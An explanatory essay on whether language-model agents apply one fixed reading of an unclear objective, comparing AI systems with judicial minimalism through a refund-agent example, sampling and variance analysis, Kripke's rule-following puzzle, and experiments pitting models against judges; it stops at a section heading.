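# Do language-model agents apply one fixed reading of an objective?

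## The contrast between judges and optimizers, and how a language-model agent acts

A language-model agent is a computer program that pursues a goal by generating text and using tools, such as a customer database or a payment system, over several steps. Its objective is the goal or instruction it works under, which it receives in words, through training, or both. Words are often unclear, and an agent has to act even when its instruction fits two interpretations. A court likewise has to decide a case when a statute fits two interpretations, which is why some writers on AI have turned to law for help. One argument that courts handle this better is that they interpret unclear texts one case at a time, so their mistakes stay small, while an AI system picks one interpretation and applies it across millions of actions. This argument treats the AI system as an optimizer, meaning a system that looks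 for whichever actions score best by some fixed measure.

Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of refund requests and instructs it to "refund customers who were treated unfairly". The instruction doesn't define "unfairly". On the narrow reading, the company treats a customer unfairly only when it breaks its own terms. On the broad reading, a harsh outcome is enough, even if the company kept to its terms. A reading is one way of settling what an unclear objective requires, stated so that it gives verdicts on new cases. A verdict is what the agent decides or does in one case.

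| Request | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| The company charged a fee that its terms rule out | Refund | Refund |
| The customer was in hospital for the whole 30-day return period and sent the goods back on day 31 | No refund | Refund |
| The customer changed her mind after three months | No refund | No refund |

The two readings give different answers only on the hospital request. A manager who checked the agent's work on the other two kinds of request would find no mistakes and couldn't tell how the agent understands "unfairly". If the company meant the narrow reading, an agent using the broad one pays out money the company should have kept, while the opposite mistake turns away people just out of hospital.

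### The argument in premises

Spelled out, the comparison with courts runs as follows.

1. An unclear text or objective fits at least two readings, and in some cases the readings give different verdicts.
2. Courts settle unclear texts one case at a time and decide little beyond the dispute in front of them.
3. A court's mistaken interpretation therefore stays local until someone corrects it.
4. An AI system settles on one reading of its objective and applies that reading to every action it takes.
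5. The system acts so often and so fast that a great many actions go by before anyone checks them.
6. A mistaken reading is therefore everywhere at once, in every action on which the readings disagree.

The same misunderstanding therefore does more harm in an AI system than in a court, and the law's long record of coping with unclear texts is no reason to feel reassured about unclear objectives.

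The third premise requires somebody to do the correcting, as well as narrow decisions. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how the American legal system does this. Higher courts review how lower courts interpret the law, the doctrine of stare decisis obliges courts to follow earlier rulings, and agencies and legislatures rewrite provisions that have caused trouble. The paper reports that counterparts to these mechanisms are largely missing from Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticizes and revises answers in the light of written principles.

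The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Without it, taking many actions would mean many separate chances to go wrong, which is a different danger from one mistake repeated in every action.

### Judicial minimalism

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, wrote the best-known defence of deciding one case at a time. In *The Supreme Court 1995 Term Foreword: Leaving Things Undecided* (1996), he argued that courts should offer the narrowest rationale that supports the outcome. He called this "decisional minimalism", though it is now usually called judicial minimalism.

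A minimalist ruling is narrow and shallow. Sunstein (2013) explains in *Beyond Judicial Minimalism* that a narrow ruling governs only the circumstances of the particular case. In a shallow ruling, the judges do not commit themselves to a deep theory of the provision they are applying. Judges who disagree about the foundations of law or politics can still agree on a result and on some modest reasons for it, which Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement.

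A ruling can be narrow or shallow without being both. Suppose the hospital customer sues the company under a law that forbids unfair treatment. A narrow and shallow ruling would grant a refund to a customer who spent the whole return period in hospital and was one day late, because the delay cost the seller nothing. It would leave open whether a customer who was away on business should get one too. A wide but shallow ruling might deny refunds for all late returns, simply because deadlines are useful. A narrow but deep ruling would give this customer her refund and justify it with a full philosophical account of fairness.

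Sunstein defends minimalism partly as a way to limit error. In the 1996 essay he wanted courts to make decisions less burdensome and mistakes less likely and less serious. A judge who lays down a wide rule settles cases that nobody has yet argued before her, and those cases may differ in ways she cannot foresee. Sunstein (2005), in *Testing Minimalism*, says minimalists accept uncertainty because they tend to think it a smaller risk than settling a hard question too early. He also has political reasons. Sunstein (1999), in *One Case At A Time*, argued that the US Supreme Court had encouraged public debate on matters such as affirmative action and the right to die by avoiding broad rulings that would have cut it off. A court that avoids fundamental questions also shows a kind of respect to citizens who disagree about them.

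The political reasons have little to do with refund agents, but the argument about error applies directly. That argument is that a mistaken decision can do more damage the wider it is, and premise 4 describes the widest possible decision.

Premises 2 and 3 use Sunstein's account of minimalism, which calls for two cautions. First, minimalism is mainly advice to judges, although Sunstein also presented deciding one case at a time as the most striking feature of modern constitutional law, and Chief Justice John Roberts has adopted a similar maxim that a court which need not decide more must not decide more. Second, Sunstein accepts that minimalism is sometimes the wrong policy, and the American judge Diane Sykes sides with critics who find that it gives judges no real guidance, in *Minimalism and Its Limits*, a 2014 lecture that quotes the Roberts maxim.

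The other caution concerns the word "local". Sykes points out that minimalists also favour a strong form of stare decisis, so after a narrow ruling for the hospital customer, the next customer with the same story should win too. A mistaken narrow ruling therefore affects every case like the first one, but not cases that differ from it.

### The case for the premise about AI

Writing about algorithms in *Governing by Algorithm?*, Sunstein (2022) endorsed something close to the fourth premise. He observed that human officials are "noisy", meaning that their judgments vary in ways nobody wants, and wrote that "algorithms eliminate noise". He counted this as a benefit because it prevents unequal treatment. The same uniformity is the worry in premise 6, because an algorithm that treats like cases alike will also repeat its mistakes across them. Sunstein had in mind algorithms that make statistical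 predictions for government agencies. A formula that turns a fixed list of inputs into a risk score returns the same score for the same inputs every time, but it does not follow that a language model will be as consistent.

A related literature discusses algorithmic monoculture, which Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, define as the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a certain type. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) applies the idea to law and warns that when many institutions rely on one system, they risk correlated failures, which affect many decisions together. The warning applies even if that system is more accurate than any single alternative. Hedden and Raghavan are less worried. For instance, they doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that the same people will be rejected everywhere.

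Developers share some of the concern. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of how it wants its Claude models to behave, warns that because Claude operates at scale, its errors can "compound or be duplicated across conversations". It also describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices", and recommends imagining a thousand different users who all send the same message. This supports premise 4 well but does not fully establish it, because a policy in this sense fixes a response to a given context. Two customers with different stories give the agent different contexts, so a single policy could read the objective broadly for the first and narrowly for the second.

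Other work casts doubt on the premise that a model has a single reading to spread. He et al. worry that a model without the law's safeguards will be inconsistent. Told to "minimize harm", it might count only physical harm or also include emotional and reputational harm, and it might switch between the two unpredictably, as in the refund problem. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) goes further and compares models to judges. A model extends the patterns in its training data to a new prompt, much as a judge extends the patterns in earlier cases to a new dispute, and Caputo calls the model's answer "a kind of holding". He expects the comparison to extend to agents whose actions are directed by a language model. Whether such an agent is more like a judge or an optimizer depends on how the model gets from an instruction to an action.

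### From weights to an action

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them until the model predicts text well and behaves roughly as its developer wants. Once the model is in service, the weights normally don't change until the developer releases a new version. In April 2024, after users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the model was one unchanging file loaded onto tens of thousands of identical servers. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced Clinton's comment.

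The weights do nothing until they receive a context, which is all the text given to the model at a given moment. The refund agent's context begins with a system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions, including the sentence about unfair treatment. The customer's message comes next. As the agent works, the context grows to include tool results, such as the order record and the delivery date.

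From the weights and the context, the model computes a score for every word that could come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words.) A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If word *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over all the candidate words and *T* is a setting called temperature. The software then draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats the whole computation for the word after. The random draw is called sampling. Caputo's example is the opening "Once upon a…", which a model will probably continue with "time" but could continue with "midnight dreary", as in Poe's poem.

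Suppose the refund agent has written "The customer's complaint is" and only two continuations are at all likely, "justified" with a score of 2 and "unjustified" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the model writes "justified" about 73% of the time. At 0.5 it does so about 88% of the time, and as the temperature approaches zero, the probability approaches 100%. A single draw can matter because each word becomes part of the context for all the later ones. An agent that happens to begin its reasoning with "Under our terms" tends toward a different conclusion than one that begins with "This customer has had a hard time".

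A language-model agent acts through tools. The model writes a request in a set format, for example to look up an order, and an ordinary program carries it out and adds the result to the context. This repeats until the model writes either a request that issues a refund or a message that declines one.

A company with thousands of customers starts a separate run of the model, called an instance, for each request. Instances have separate contexts and do not share memory, as *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* points out, and many exist only long enough to finish one small task. This weakens Caputo's comparison with judges, because later judges can draw on an earlier judge's holding. The refund agent's decision about Monday's hospital customer does not change the model's weights, and the instance that handles Tuesday's hospital customer cannot see that decision unless the company stores and supplies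 it.

Two instances of the refund agent therefore share their weights and any text that appears in both contexts, mainly the system prompt. This overlap is the basis for premise 4, and a substantial one. But neither the weights nor the prompt need contain the narrow or the broad reading explicitly. Together they determine a set of probabilities for each context.

Shared text can also lead instances to the same reading. Anthropic describes arrangements in which one instance of Claude directs others, acting toward them roughly as a company or user would. If the directing instance passed on the refund instruction as "refund customers where we broke our terms", every instance it directs would start from the narrow reading, even if the weights alone would have led to a broader one.

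### Facts, wording and sampling

Verdicts can differ at three points in this process. The facts may differ, as when one customer was in hospital and another was on holiday. The text may differ while the facts stay the same, as when one customer writes "I was in hospital until day 30" and another writes "Your deadline passed while I lay in a hospital bed", or when the company moves the refund instruction from the top of its system prompt to the bottom. Finally, the context may be exactly the same, but sampling may produce a different verdict.

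The model receives both a difference in facts and a difference in wording as different text. Nothing in the computation labels the hospital stay as relevant and the tone of the complaint as irrelevant. If the model treats them differently, that is because training shaped its weights to do so, and training may have taught the distinction well or badly.

It is hard to tell from a changed verdict whether a model has changed its reading of the rules. He and colleagues gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model, control of an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. A couple wanted to ride down to the lobby during a lockdown against a deadly virus, and the model shut them inside. When told in a later prompt that some time had passed, it let them out under the same laws, saying that further confinement risked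 doing more harm than good. A single reading that weighs the harms on each side would produce both verdicts, because the harm of confinement grows with time. The model could also have switched from a reading on which infection is the harm that matters to one on which confinement matters more. Nor can a single exchange rule out chance, since the model might have released the couple at the start if the same prompt had been run again.

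The refund agent raises the same difficulty. If it pays one customer who was in hospital and refuses another, the second may have had a planned operation and plenty of time to return the goods beforehand. The second may instead have only written a ruder message, or may have sent the same message and received a different decision because of random sampling.

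## What it means to apply one reading

The claim that an agent applies one fixed reading of its objective can mean at least four things. For the refund agent they are:

- Same weights: every instance runs the same model.
- Same stated rule: every instance works from the same statement of what "unfairly" means, or gives that statement when asked.
- Same verdicts: two customers get the same decision whenever the relevant facts of their requests are the same.
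- Same probabilities: two instances that receive exactly the same input have the same chance of paying the refund.

These claims are easy to confuse. A company's ten thousand instances share their weights, but that is far from showing that they share an interpretation. The argument about courts and AI systems depends on the claim about verdicts.

### Same weights and same probabilities

A frozen model is one whose weights no longer change, so it has the same weights everywhere and, almost by definition, the same probabilities. We can't infer from this how the model understands "unfairly", because a fixed function can still respond to anything in its input. For example, a fixed function could use the narrow reading for customers who write in capital letters and the broad reading for everybody else.

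In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) constructed a single transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and proved that the right prompt can make it compute any computable function, meaning any function that some computer program can work out. The network's weights stay fixed, so the prompt determines which function it computes. The prompt is a small program, written in instructions such as "move left", "write 1" or "jump to another instruction if this cell holds 0". The network carries out the program and writes down each step as it goes. Its weights can't store every function separately, because there are infinitely many functions and a finite number of weights.

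Once someone has coded the facts of a refund request as data, the narrow and broad readings are both computable, so one set of weights can apply either. The capital-letters function is computable too, so even a shared prompt doesn't guarantee a single reading. The theorem concerns a specially built network with exact arithmetic, and a trained model won't follow every prompt. Training may well make one reading of "unfairly" much more likely than another. But anyone who claims this has to show it from the model's verdicts, because it doesn't follow from the instances sharing weights.

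In practice, a model given the same input may compute slightly different probabilities each time. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A busy server processes many users' requests together, and how many it processes at once can change the order of the additions. Horace He traced this effect in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). In his test, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts, but all 1,000 produced the same text once the order no longer depended on the server's load. This effect is another source of noise in the refund agent's decisions.

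Even if a model gave exactly the same probabilities whenever it received the same message, that would constrain the agent very little. Two customers almost never send the same message, so this rarely applies to a pair of real requests. And a model that gives a request a 50% chance of a refund every time has no settled answer, since it may grant the refund one time and refuse it the next.

### Same stated rule

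The company could add a sentence to its system prompt: "We treat a customer unfairly only if we break our own terms." Every instance would then see the narrow reading stated explicitly, but its verdicts might not follow that reading.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, tested how well language models apply explicit rules. In one experiment they gave models a procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked for every step. On five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right but carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90. In another experiment the model first turned a school problem into a general formula, such as (*a* − *b* − *c*) × *d* for the income from selling the day's eggs left after breakfast and baking, and then had to use its formula on a new problem with the same structure.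 Qwen3-32B wrote the correct formula for 191 problems. It then solved 181 of the matching problems with ordinary numbers, but only 90 with the most demanding numbers.

So a model can reach the right answer without using the stated rule, or state the right rule and still answer wrongly. The figures are weak evidence of how often a current refund agent would stray from its prompt, because they come from older open models and a slip in long arithmetic is not the same as understanding an instruction differently. They do show that agreeing on how to state a rule is different from agreeing on verdicts. The added sentence also needs interpreting. It settles the request about the forbidden fee, but if the terms promise "prompt delivery", someone still has to decide whether nine days is prompt.

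### Same verdicts

The argument depends on this claim because a mistaken broad reading makes the company lose money on every request like the hospital customer's only if the agent pays every time. If payment varied with the customer's tone or by chance, the company would lose money on only some of those requests.

The argument requires only that the verdicts agree whenever the relevant facts agree, not the other three claims. If they do, the mistake spreads just as far when the instances run on different models or explain themselves differently. The agreement doesn't have to be perfect, because an agent that mistakenly pays 98% of hospital customers does nearly as much damage as one that pays them all.

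The reading determines which facts are relevant. The hospital stay matters on the broad reading but not on the narrow one, so an observer has to propose a reading before she can check whether the agent sticks to it. Applying one reading also takes more than treating like cases alike. An agent might always pay after a four-day hospital stay, always refuse after five days and always pay after six. It would be consistent, but nobody could use its past verdicts to predict what it would do after seven days. A mistaken reading can spread to new cases only if some rule connects them with the old ones.

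### The objection from rule-following

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned whether any record of behaviour can show which rule somebody is following. Saul Kripke gave this doubt its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He described his version as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*).

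Suppose a woman who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, she should have answered 5. Every sum she had done before fits both functions. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* reproduces a passage in which Kripke observes that he had given himself only a finite number of examples of the function he meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that it doesn't help to say she learned a general rule for addition, because the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that rule in the same way.

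The same goes for the refund agent. If it has decided 10,000 requests, none for more than $500, and every verdict fits the narrow reading, then the verdicts also fit a reading that is narrow up to $500 and broad above it. That reading is as contrived as quus. The ordinary broad reading is less contrived, and the verdicts fit it too if nobody like the hospital customer appears among the 10,000.

One reply is that the woman means addition because she is disposed to give the sum when asked. Kripke objected that some numbers are too large for her to take in, so she has no disposition to give their sum. This objection is weaker for the refund agent, because anyone who has its weights can run it on any request that fits within its maximum context length.

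His objection about mistakes is harder to answer. The Stanford entry gives the example of someone who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If she means whatever function she is disposed to compute, 28 is the right answer and she never makes a mistake. Similarly, suppose the refund agent pays polite hospital customers and refuses rude ones. We can't tell from its dispositions whether it is misapplying the broad reading to rude customers or correctly applying a reading that makes refunds depend on politeness.

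In Kripke's own solution, an answer counts as correct because it stands up to correction by a community. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) concludes that a machine can produce outputs that match a rule without following the rule, because following one requires a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what it does. Barman and colleagues similarly contrast a speaker, whom other people continue to correct, with a model under test, which is checked against a fixed set of past judgments.

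The argument about courts and AI systems doesn't depend on whether the agent follows the broad reading or only behaves as if it did, since the money leaves the company's account either way. For this purpose, a reading is worth attributing to an agent if a short statement of it predicts the agent's verdicts on new cases. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) defends a similar view of what makes a pattern real. The philosopher of science James McAllister gives Dennett's two criteria as projectability, meaning that the pattern continues to hold in new instances, and economy of description. A list of the 10,000 past verdicts meets neither criterion. The reading that switches at $500 is one clause longer than the narrow reading, and the extra clause is justified only if the agent behaves differently on larger purchases.

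Philosophers have tried something similar on Kripke's puzzle. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* quotes David Lewis, who held that "quadding is worse by a disjunction" than adding and is therefore less eligible as a meaning. It also quotes James Shaw, for whom addition is "the most regular and uniform continuation" of the good uses a speaker has made of the word. Kripke and Crispin Wright object to appeals to simplicity because a speaker knows directly what she means by "plus", without looking for the simplest hypothesis about her past behaviour. This is a serious objection to a theory of what speakers mean, but it doesn't apply to a manager watching the refund agent, because she has to infer its reading from its behaviour.

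Under the practical reply, any reading we attribute to an agent is always provisional because, as Barman and colleagues point out, success on new test cases only makes a finite record longer. The attribution is also a matter of degree, since a stated reading may predict nearly all of an agent's verdicts or only somewhat more than half.

### Splitting the variation into three parts

When a reading predicts only some of the verdicts, it helps to know what the rest depend on. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, divides the variation among facts, wording and sampling. Let *y* be 1 if the agent pays a refund and 0 if it refuses, let *c* be the case, meaning the facts of the request, and let *w* be the wording. Then

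Var(y) = Var_c(E[y | c]) + E_c[Var_w(E[y | c, w])] + E[Var(y | c, w)]

E means an average, and Var means a variance, the average squared distance from that average. A verdict that comes out as "refund" with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The variance is zero when the verdict is certain and highest, at 0.25, when *p* is 0.5.

The facts component, Var_c(E[y | c]), measures how much the chance of a refund, averaged over wordings, varies from case to case. The wording component, E_c[Var_w(E[y | c, w])], measures how much the chance of a refund varies when the same case is worded differently, averaged over cases. The sampling component, E[Var(y | c, w)], measures how much the verdict varies when the agent gets the same case in the same words again.

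Researchers who test language models use the same idea. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adds terms for the prompt's wording and for how the effect of that wording varies between questions.

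Suppose the refund agent sees only two cases, equally often. In case A, the company has clearly failed the customer, for example by charging a fee its terms don't allow. In case B, the company has kept to its terms but the outcome is harsh, as it was for the hospital customer. Each case comes in two wordings, which are also equally common. The chances of a refund are as follows.

| Case | First wording | Second wording | Average |
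|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear failure of service | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| B: terms kept, harsh outcome | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Overall the agent pays 70% of the time, so the total variance is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21.

- Facts: the case averages, 0.90 and 0.50, each lie 0.20 from 0.70, and 0.20² = 0.040.
- Wording: in case A the two chances lie 0.05 from their average, which gives 0.0025, and in case B they lie 0.20 from it, which gives 0.04. The average of the two is 0.02125.
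- Sampling: *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.0475 and 0.1275 for the two wordings of case A and 0.21 for both wordings of case B. The average of the four is 0.14875.

The parts add up to 0.21. Sampling supplies about 71% of the variation, facts 19% and wording 10%.

Neither reading of "unfairly" describes this agent well. The narrow reading predicts a refund in case A and a refusal in case B, while the broad reading predicts a refund in both, and each is right 70% of the time. Predicting the narrow reading when the complaint uses the first wording and the broad reading when it uses the second is right 80% of the time. But that rule is not a reading of "unfairly", because how a complaint is phrased is not part of what the word means.

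### Taking the likelier answer

The company could remove chance by always taking the more likely answer, for instance by running each request many times and going with the majority. The sampling part then drops to zero. The agent pays in case A under both wordings, but in case B it pays only under the second. The part for facts becomes 0.0625 and the part for wording 0.125, so the total falls only from 0.21 to 0.1875.

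On these two cases, the agent now always applies the narrow reading under the first wording and the broad reading under the second. A manager who tested only one wording and a colleague who tested only the other would each find the agent perfectly consistent, but they would reach different conclusions about which reading it applies. If the wording that varies is the company's own instruction, all the instances receive the same version at any one time, so they all favor the same reading.

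Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, describe the same problem for models that compare two answers and pick the better one. Suppose two such models each pick answer A half the time, but one picks at random whatever the prompt, while the other always picks A under half of the prompts and always B under the rest. Repeating a single prompt reveals the first model's randomness but makes the second look completely reliable.

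Lowering the temperature reduces random variation with less computation than taking a majority, but it acts on the choice of each word. Even at temperature zero, the most likely word at each step may not lead to the most likely verdict. Messing notes that temperature zero hides a model's uncertainty without removing it, and that in a long chain of reasoning it can lock in an early word that doesn't reflect the range of answers the model would otherwise give.

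Feng and colleagues also show that lowering the temperature can make answers depend less on chance and more on wording. Their simplest model has two prompts that favor opposite answers equally strongly, as the two wordings do in case B. If the verdict were a single sampled word, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would move the chances in case B from 0.30 and 0.70 to about 0.16 and 0.84. For case B alone, the wording part would rise from 0.04 to about 0.12 and the sampling part would fall from 0.21 to about 0.13, leaving their sum at 0.25. The same shift appeared in a Qwen model, whose estimated dependence on wording grew nearly fivefold as the temperature went from 1 to 0.

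### What the formula leaves out

The three parts depend on the agent's caseload as well as on the agent. If nine requests in ten were like case A, the part for facts in the original example would shrink from 0.04 to about 0.014, even though the agent hadn't changed. The split also requires each case to appear in both wordings. If every customer in case A used the first wording and every customer in case B used the second, the wording part would be zero, and any effect of wording would count as an effect of facts.

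The part of the variance that comes from facts can be large even when an agent responds to the wrong facts, because the formula doesn't account for which facts ought to matter. Suppose one agent always pays in case A and always refuses in case B, as the narrow reading requires. Another pays customers whose surnames begin with A to M and refuses the rest, and the two groups are equally large. Both agents have a variance of 0.25, all of it from facts.

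Before calculating anything, someone also has to decide which differences between prompts are facts and which are wording. Messing requires different versions of a prompt to measure the same thing, which is easy to check when only the punctuation changes. But suppose one version of a complaint adds that the customer couldn't pay her rent that month. On the broad reading, this is a new fact because it makes the outcome harsher. On the narrow reading, it is only a more moving way to make the same request. Classifying the sentence as fact or wording therefore already means choosing a reading of "unfairly".

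## Evidence that a model settles on one reading

Experiments on legal decisions partly avoid this problem because the law specifies in advance which facts should count. A researcher can write several versions of one case, changing a legally relevant fact in some and an irrelevant one in others, and see which changes affect the decision. Several such experiments support the claim that a system settles on one reading of its objective and applies it to every action, which is premise 4 of the argument about courts and AI systems.

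### A war-crimes appeal

One of these experiments began as a study of human judges. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, had 31 US federal judges decide a simulated appeal. The appeal was based on a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision, and each judge saw one of the four resulting versions. The precedent had no detectable effect, though law professors surveyed had expected it to matter more. The rates at which the judges upheld the lower court differed by 45 percent between the two defendants.

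Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and got the opposite result. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. They tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to decide more like a human judge, and none worked. The model behaved more like a law student. The decisions of 91 elite US law students on this appeal also depended on the law and not on sympathy, according to an abstract reproduced by Open Legal Blog Archive (2023).

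Legal scholars call a decision-maker who follows the rules strictly a formalist. The refund agent would be a formalist, applying the narrow reading, if it refunded forbidden fees and refused the hospital customer however moving her letter was. The rule "follow the precedent and ignore the defendant's character" predicts GPT-4o's decisions much better than it predicts the judges'. By the practical test for attributing a reading, GPT-4o had one here, and it kept that reading when Posner and Saran pushed it toward another.

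Eric Posner suggested a cause for this formalism in an April 2026 lecture. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said that models learn the "official story" of law, meaning the formal reasoning in judicial opinions, without access to what really moved the judges. The original experiment fits this explanation. Spamann and Klöhn report that the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's characteristics. A model trained on documents like these would see many appeals to precedent and no sign that sympathy affected a decision. Neither experiment tested Posner's idea, but if he is right, every instance of a model inherits the same formalism from the same training data.

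The experiment covers one dispute in four versions, however, and a strong average effect leaves room for exceptions.

### Choice of law

Posner and Saran's second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on choice of law, the question of which state's law applies when a dispute involves more than one state. Suppose a car accident happens in Kansas but everyone involved lives in Nebraska. Under an older rule, *lex loci delicti*, the court applies Kansas law because the accident happened there. Many American states have replaced this rule with a looser standard, under which the court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Here that standard points to Nebraska, because both parties live there.

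The judges' decisions came from an earlier study, *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, in which Klerman and Spamann (2024) varied three features of a fictitious accident case. The court sat in Wyoming, which uses the rule, or in South Dakota, which uses the standard. The accident happened in Kansas and the parties lived in Nebraska, or the reverse. Either the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic. Only seven or eight judges decided each of the eight versions.

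The judges had 50 minutes to decide. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced them, and no evidence that sympathy did. Their own summary, published as *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought, by Holger Spamann & Daniel M. Klerman* (Lutzi, 2023), adds that decisions were less predictable than they had expected, even under the seemingly clear rule. Judges who should have applied the standard tended to follow the old rule instead.

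GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result in every version, under both the rule and the standard. Some other language models departed from the law, as the judges had, but Posner and Saran think models are clearly developing toward formalism without mistakes. They count any departure from the law as an error, though they allow that a judge who departs from a standard may be using the discretion it gives her.

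This is better evidence for premise 4 than the war-crimes appeal. The phrase "most significant relationship" is vague, like "unfairly", but GPT-5 applied it the same way every time. It decided every version correctly, so making one party more sympathetic never changed its decision.

Criminal sentencing rarely has one correct answer, so it makes a harder test. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences from several models with sentences from judges, using the judges' average as the benchmark. Every model deviated less from that average than the judges did. The study treats this as a sign of accuracy, but it is also relevant to consistency, because sentences that are all close to one figure are also close to each other. It is less clear that the models were applying a reading any judge would recognize, since the average of harsh and lenient judges'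 sentences can be one that none of them would defend.

### Advice on breaking a contract

Experts in contract law disagree about whether a supplier may break a contract with one buyer to take a better offer from another, if he can compensate the first buyer in full and still come out ahead. Lawyers and economists call this an efficient breach. Oliver Wendell Holmes, who later became a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1897 that the duty to keep a contract means only that you must pay damages if you don't. On that reading of what a contract requires, the supplier may take the better offer. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin holds that he may not, because deliberately breaking a contract takes away a choice that belonged to the other party, and damages can't make up for this.

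In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, a 2025 Filevine working paper, Rizner reports an experiment in which he and Matthew Krzus put this question to five AI systems and collected 158,388 decisions. Rizner is a product manager at Filevine, a legal software company that therefore has a commercial interest in how lawyers choose AI tools, though it isn't obvious which results would serve that interest.

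The table shows how often three of the systems recommended breach at baseline, and by how many percentage points that rate moved when the researchers changed the question.

| Model | Baseline | Contract fixes the damages in advance | Model told to act as the client's attorney |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | No room to rise | No change |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | +19.3 | −21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.9% | +18.1 | +24.4 |

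Every model correctly calculated that breach became profitable at about $2,001. Rizner suggests that the models differed in their norms rather than in their calculations, and compares choosing a model to choosing a philosophy of contract.

The baseline rates of GPT-5 and Opus are the most direct evidence of a settled reading. The total variance, *p*(1 − *p*), is 0 for GPT-5, about 0.037 for Opus and about 0.205 for Gemini. The parts due to facts, wording and sampling must therefore all be zero for GPT-5, and they add up to only about 0.037 for Opus. Each of these two models nearly always gave the same advice, whatever changed between baseline questions. This is what we would expect if GPT-5 had settled on Holmes's reading and Opus on Shiffrin's.

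Gemini's 71.3% rate of recommending breach could come about in different ways. The model might always recommend breach in 71.3% of the scenarios and never in the others, which a single reading could explain if the scenarios differed in some relevant respect. Its advice might change with the phrasing of the question. Or it might have the same 71.3% chance of recommending breach in every scenario, in which case no reading would predict its advice on a particular contract. We can't distinguish these cases from the overall rate, because it is the same in all three.

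Even a rate of 100% is stronger evidence of a model's verdict than of the reading behind it. GPT-5's advice fits Holmes's view, but it also fits the rules "recommend whatever earns the client more" and "recommend breach whenever somebody asks about it". Only a case where these lead to different advice, such as a breach that would lose money, could distinguish them.

A partial test of this kind comes from adding a liquidated-damages clause, which states in advance what a party must pay for breaking the contract. The clause raised the rate at which the models recommended breach by 8.9 points on average. The legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan had earlier found the same tendency in people. Opus's rise of 18.1 points need not mean that it stopped applying the moral reading. If a contract is a promise, a clause that sets a price for leaving can change what the parties promised, so a moralist may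 reasonably give a different verdict. On Holmes's reading, the clause should matter only if it changes the sum to be paid.

Telling the model that it is the client's attorney changes the objective, since an attorney owes loyalty to her client, but leaves the facts of the dispute the same. This instruction moved Opus and Gemini in opposite directions. Added to the baseline rates, the effects in the table would take Opus from about 4% to about 28% and Gemini from about 71% to about 50%. This difference doesn't count against premise 4 for a single company, whose instances would all shift together, but it means a customer can't infer the reading from the model's name alone.

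GPT-5's lack of response to the attorney role is weaker evidence of firmness than it looks. If the verdict were a single word sampled at a temperature of 1, Opus's move from 4% to 28% would mean that the gap between the scores for "breach" and "perform" changed by about 2.3. The same change in the other direction would take a model from 99.99% to 99.9%, which few experiments would detect. GPT-5 may therefore have been as open to influence as Opus, but started so far from 50% that its verdicts didn't change.

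### One answer to an ambiguous question

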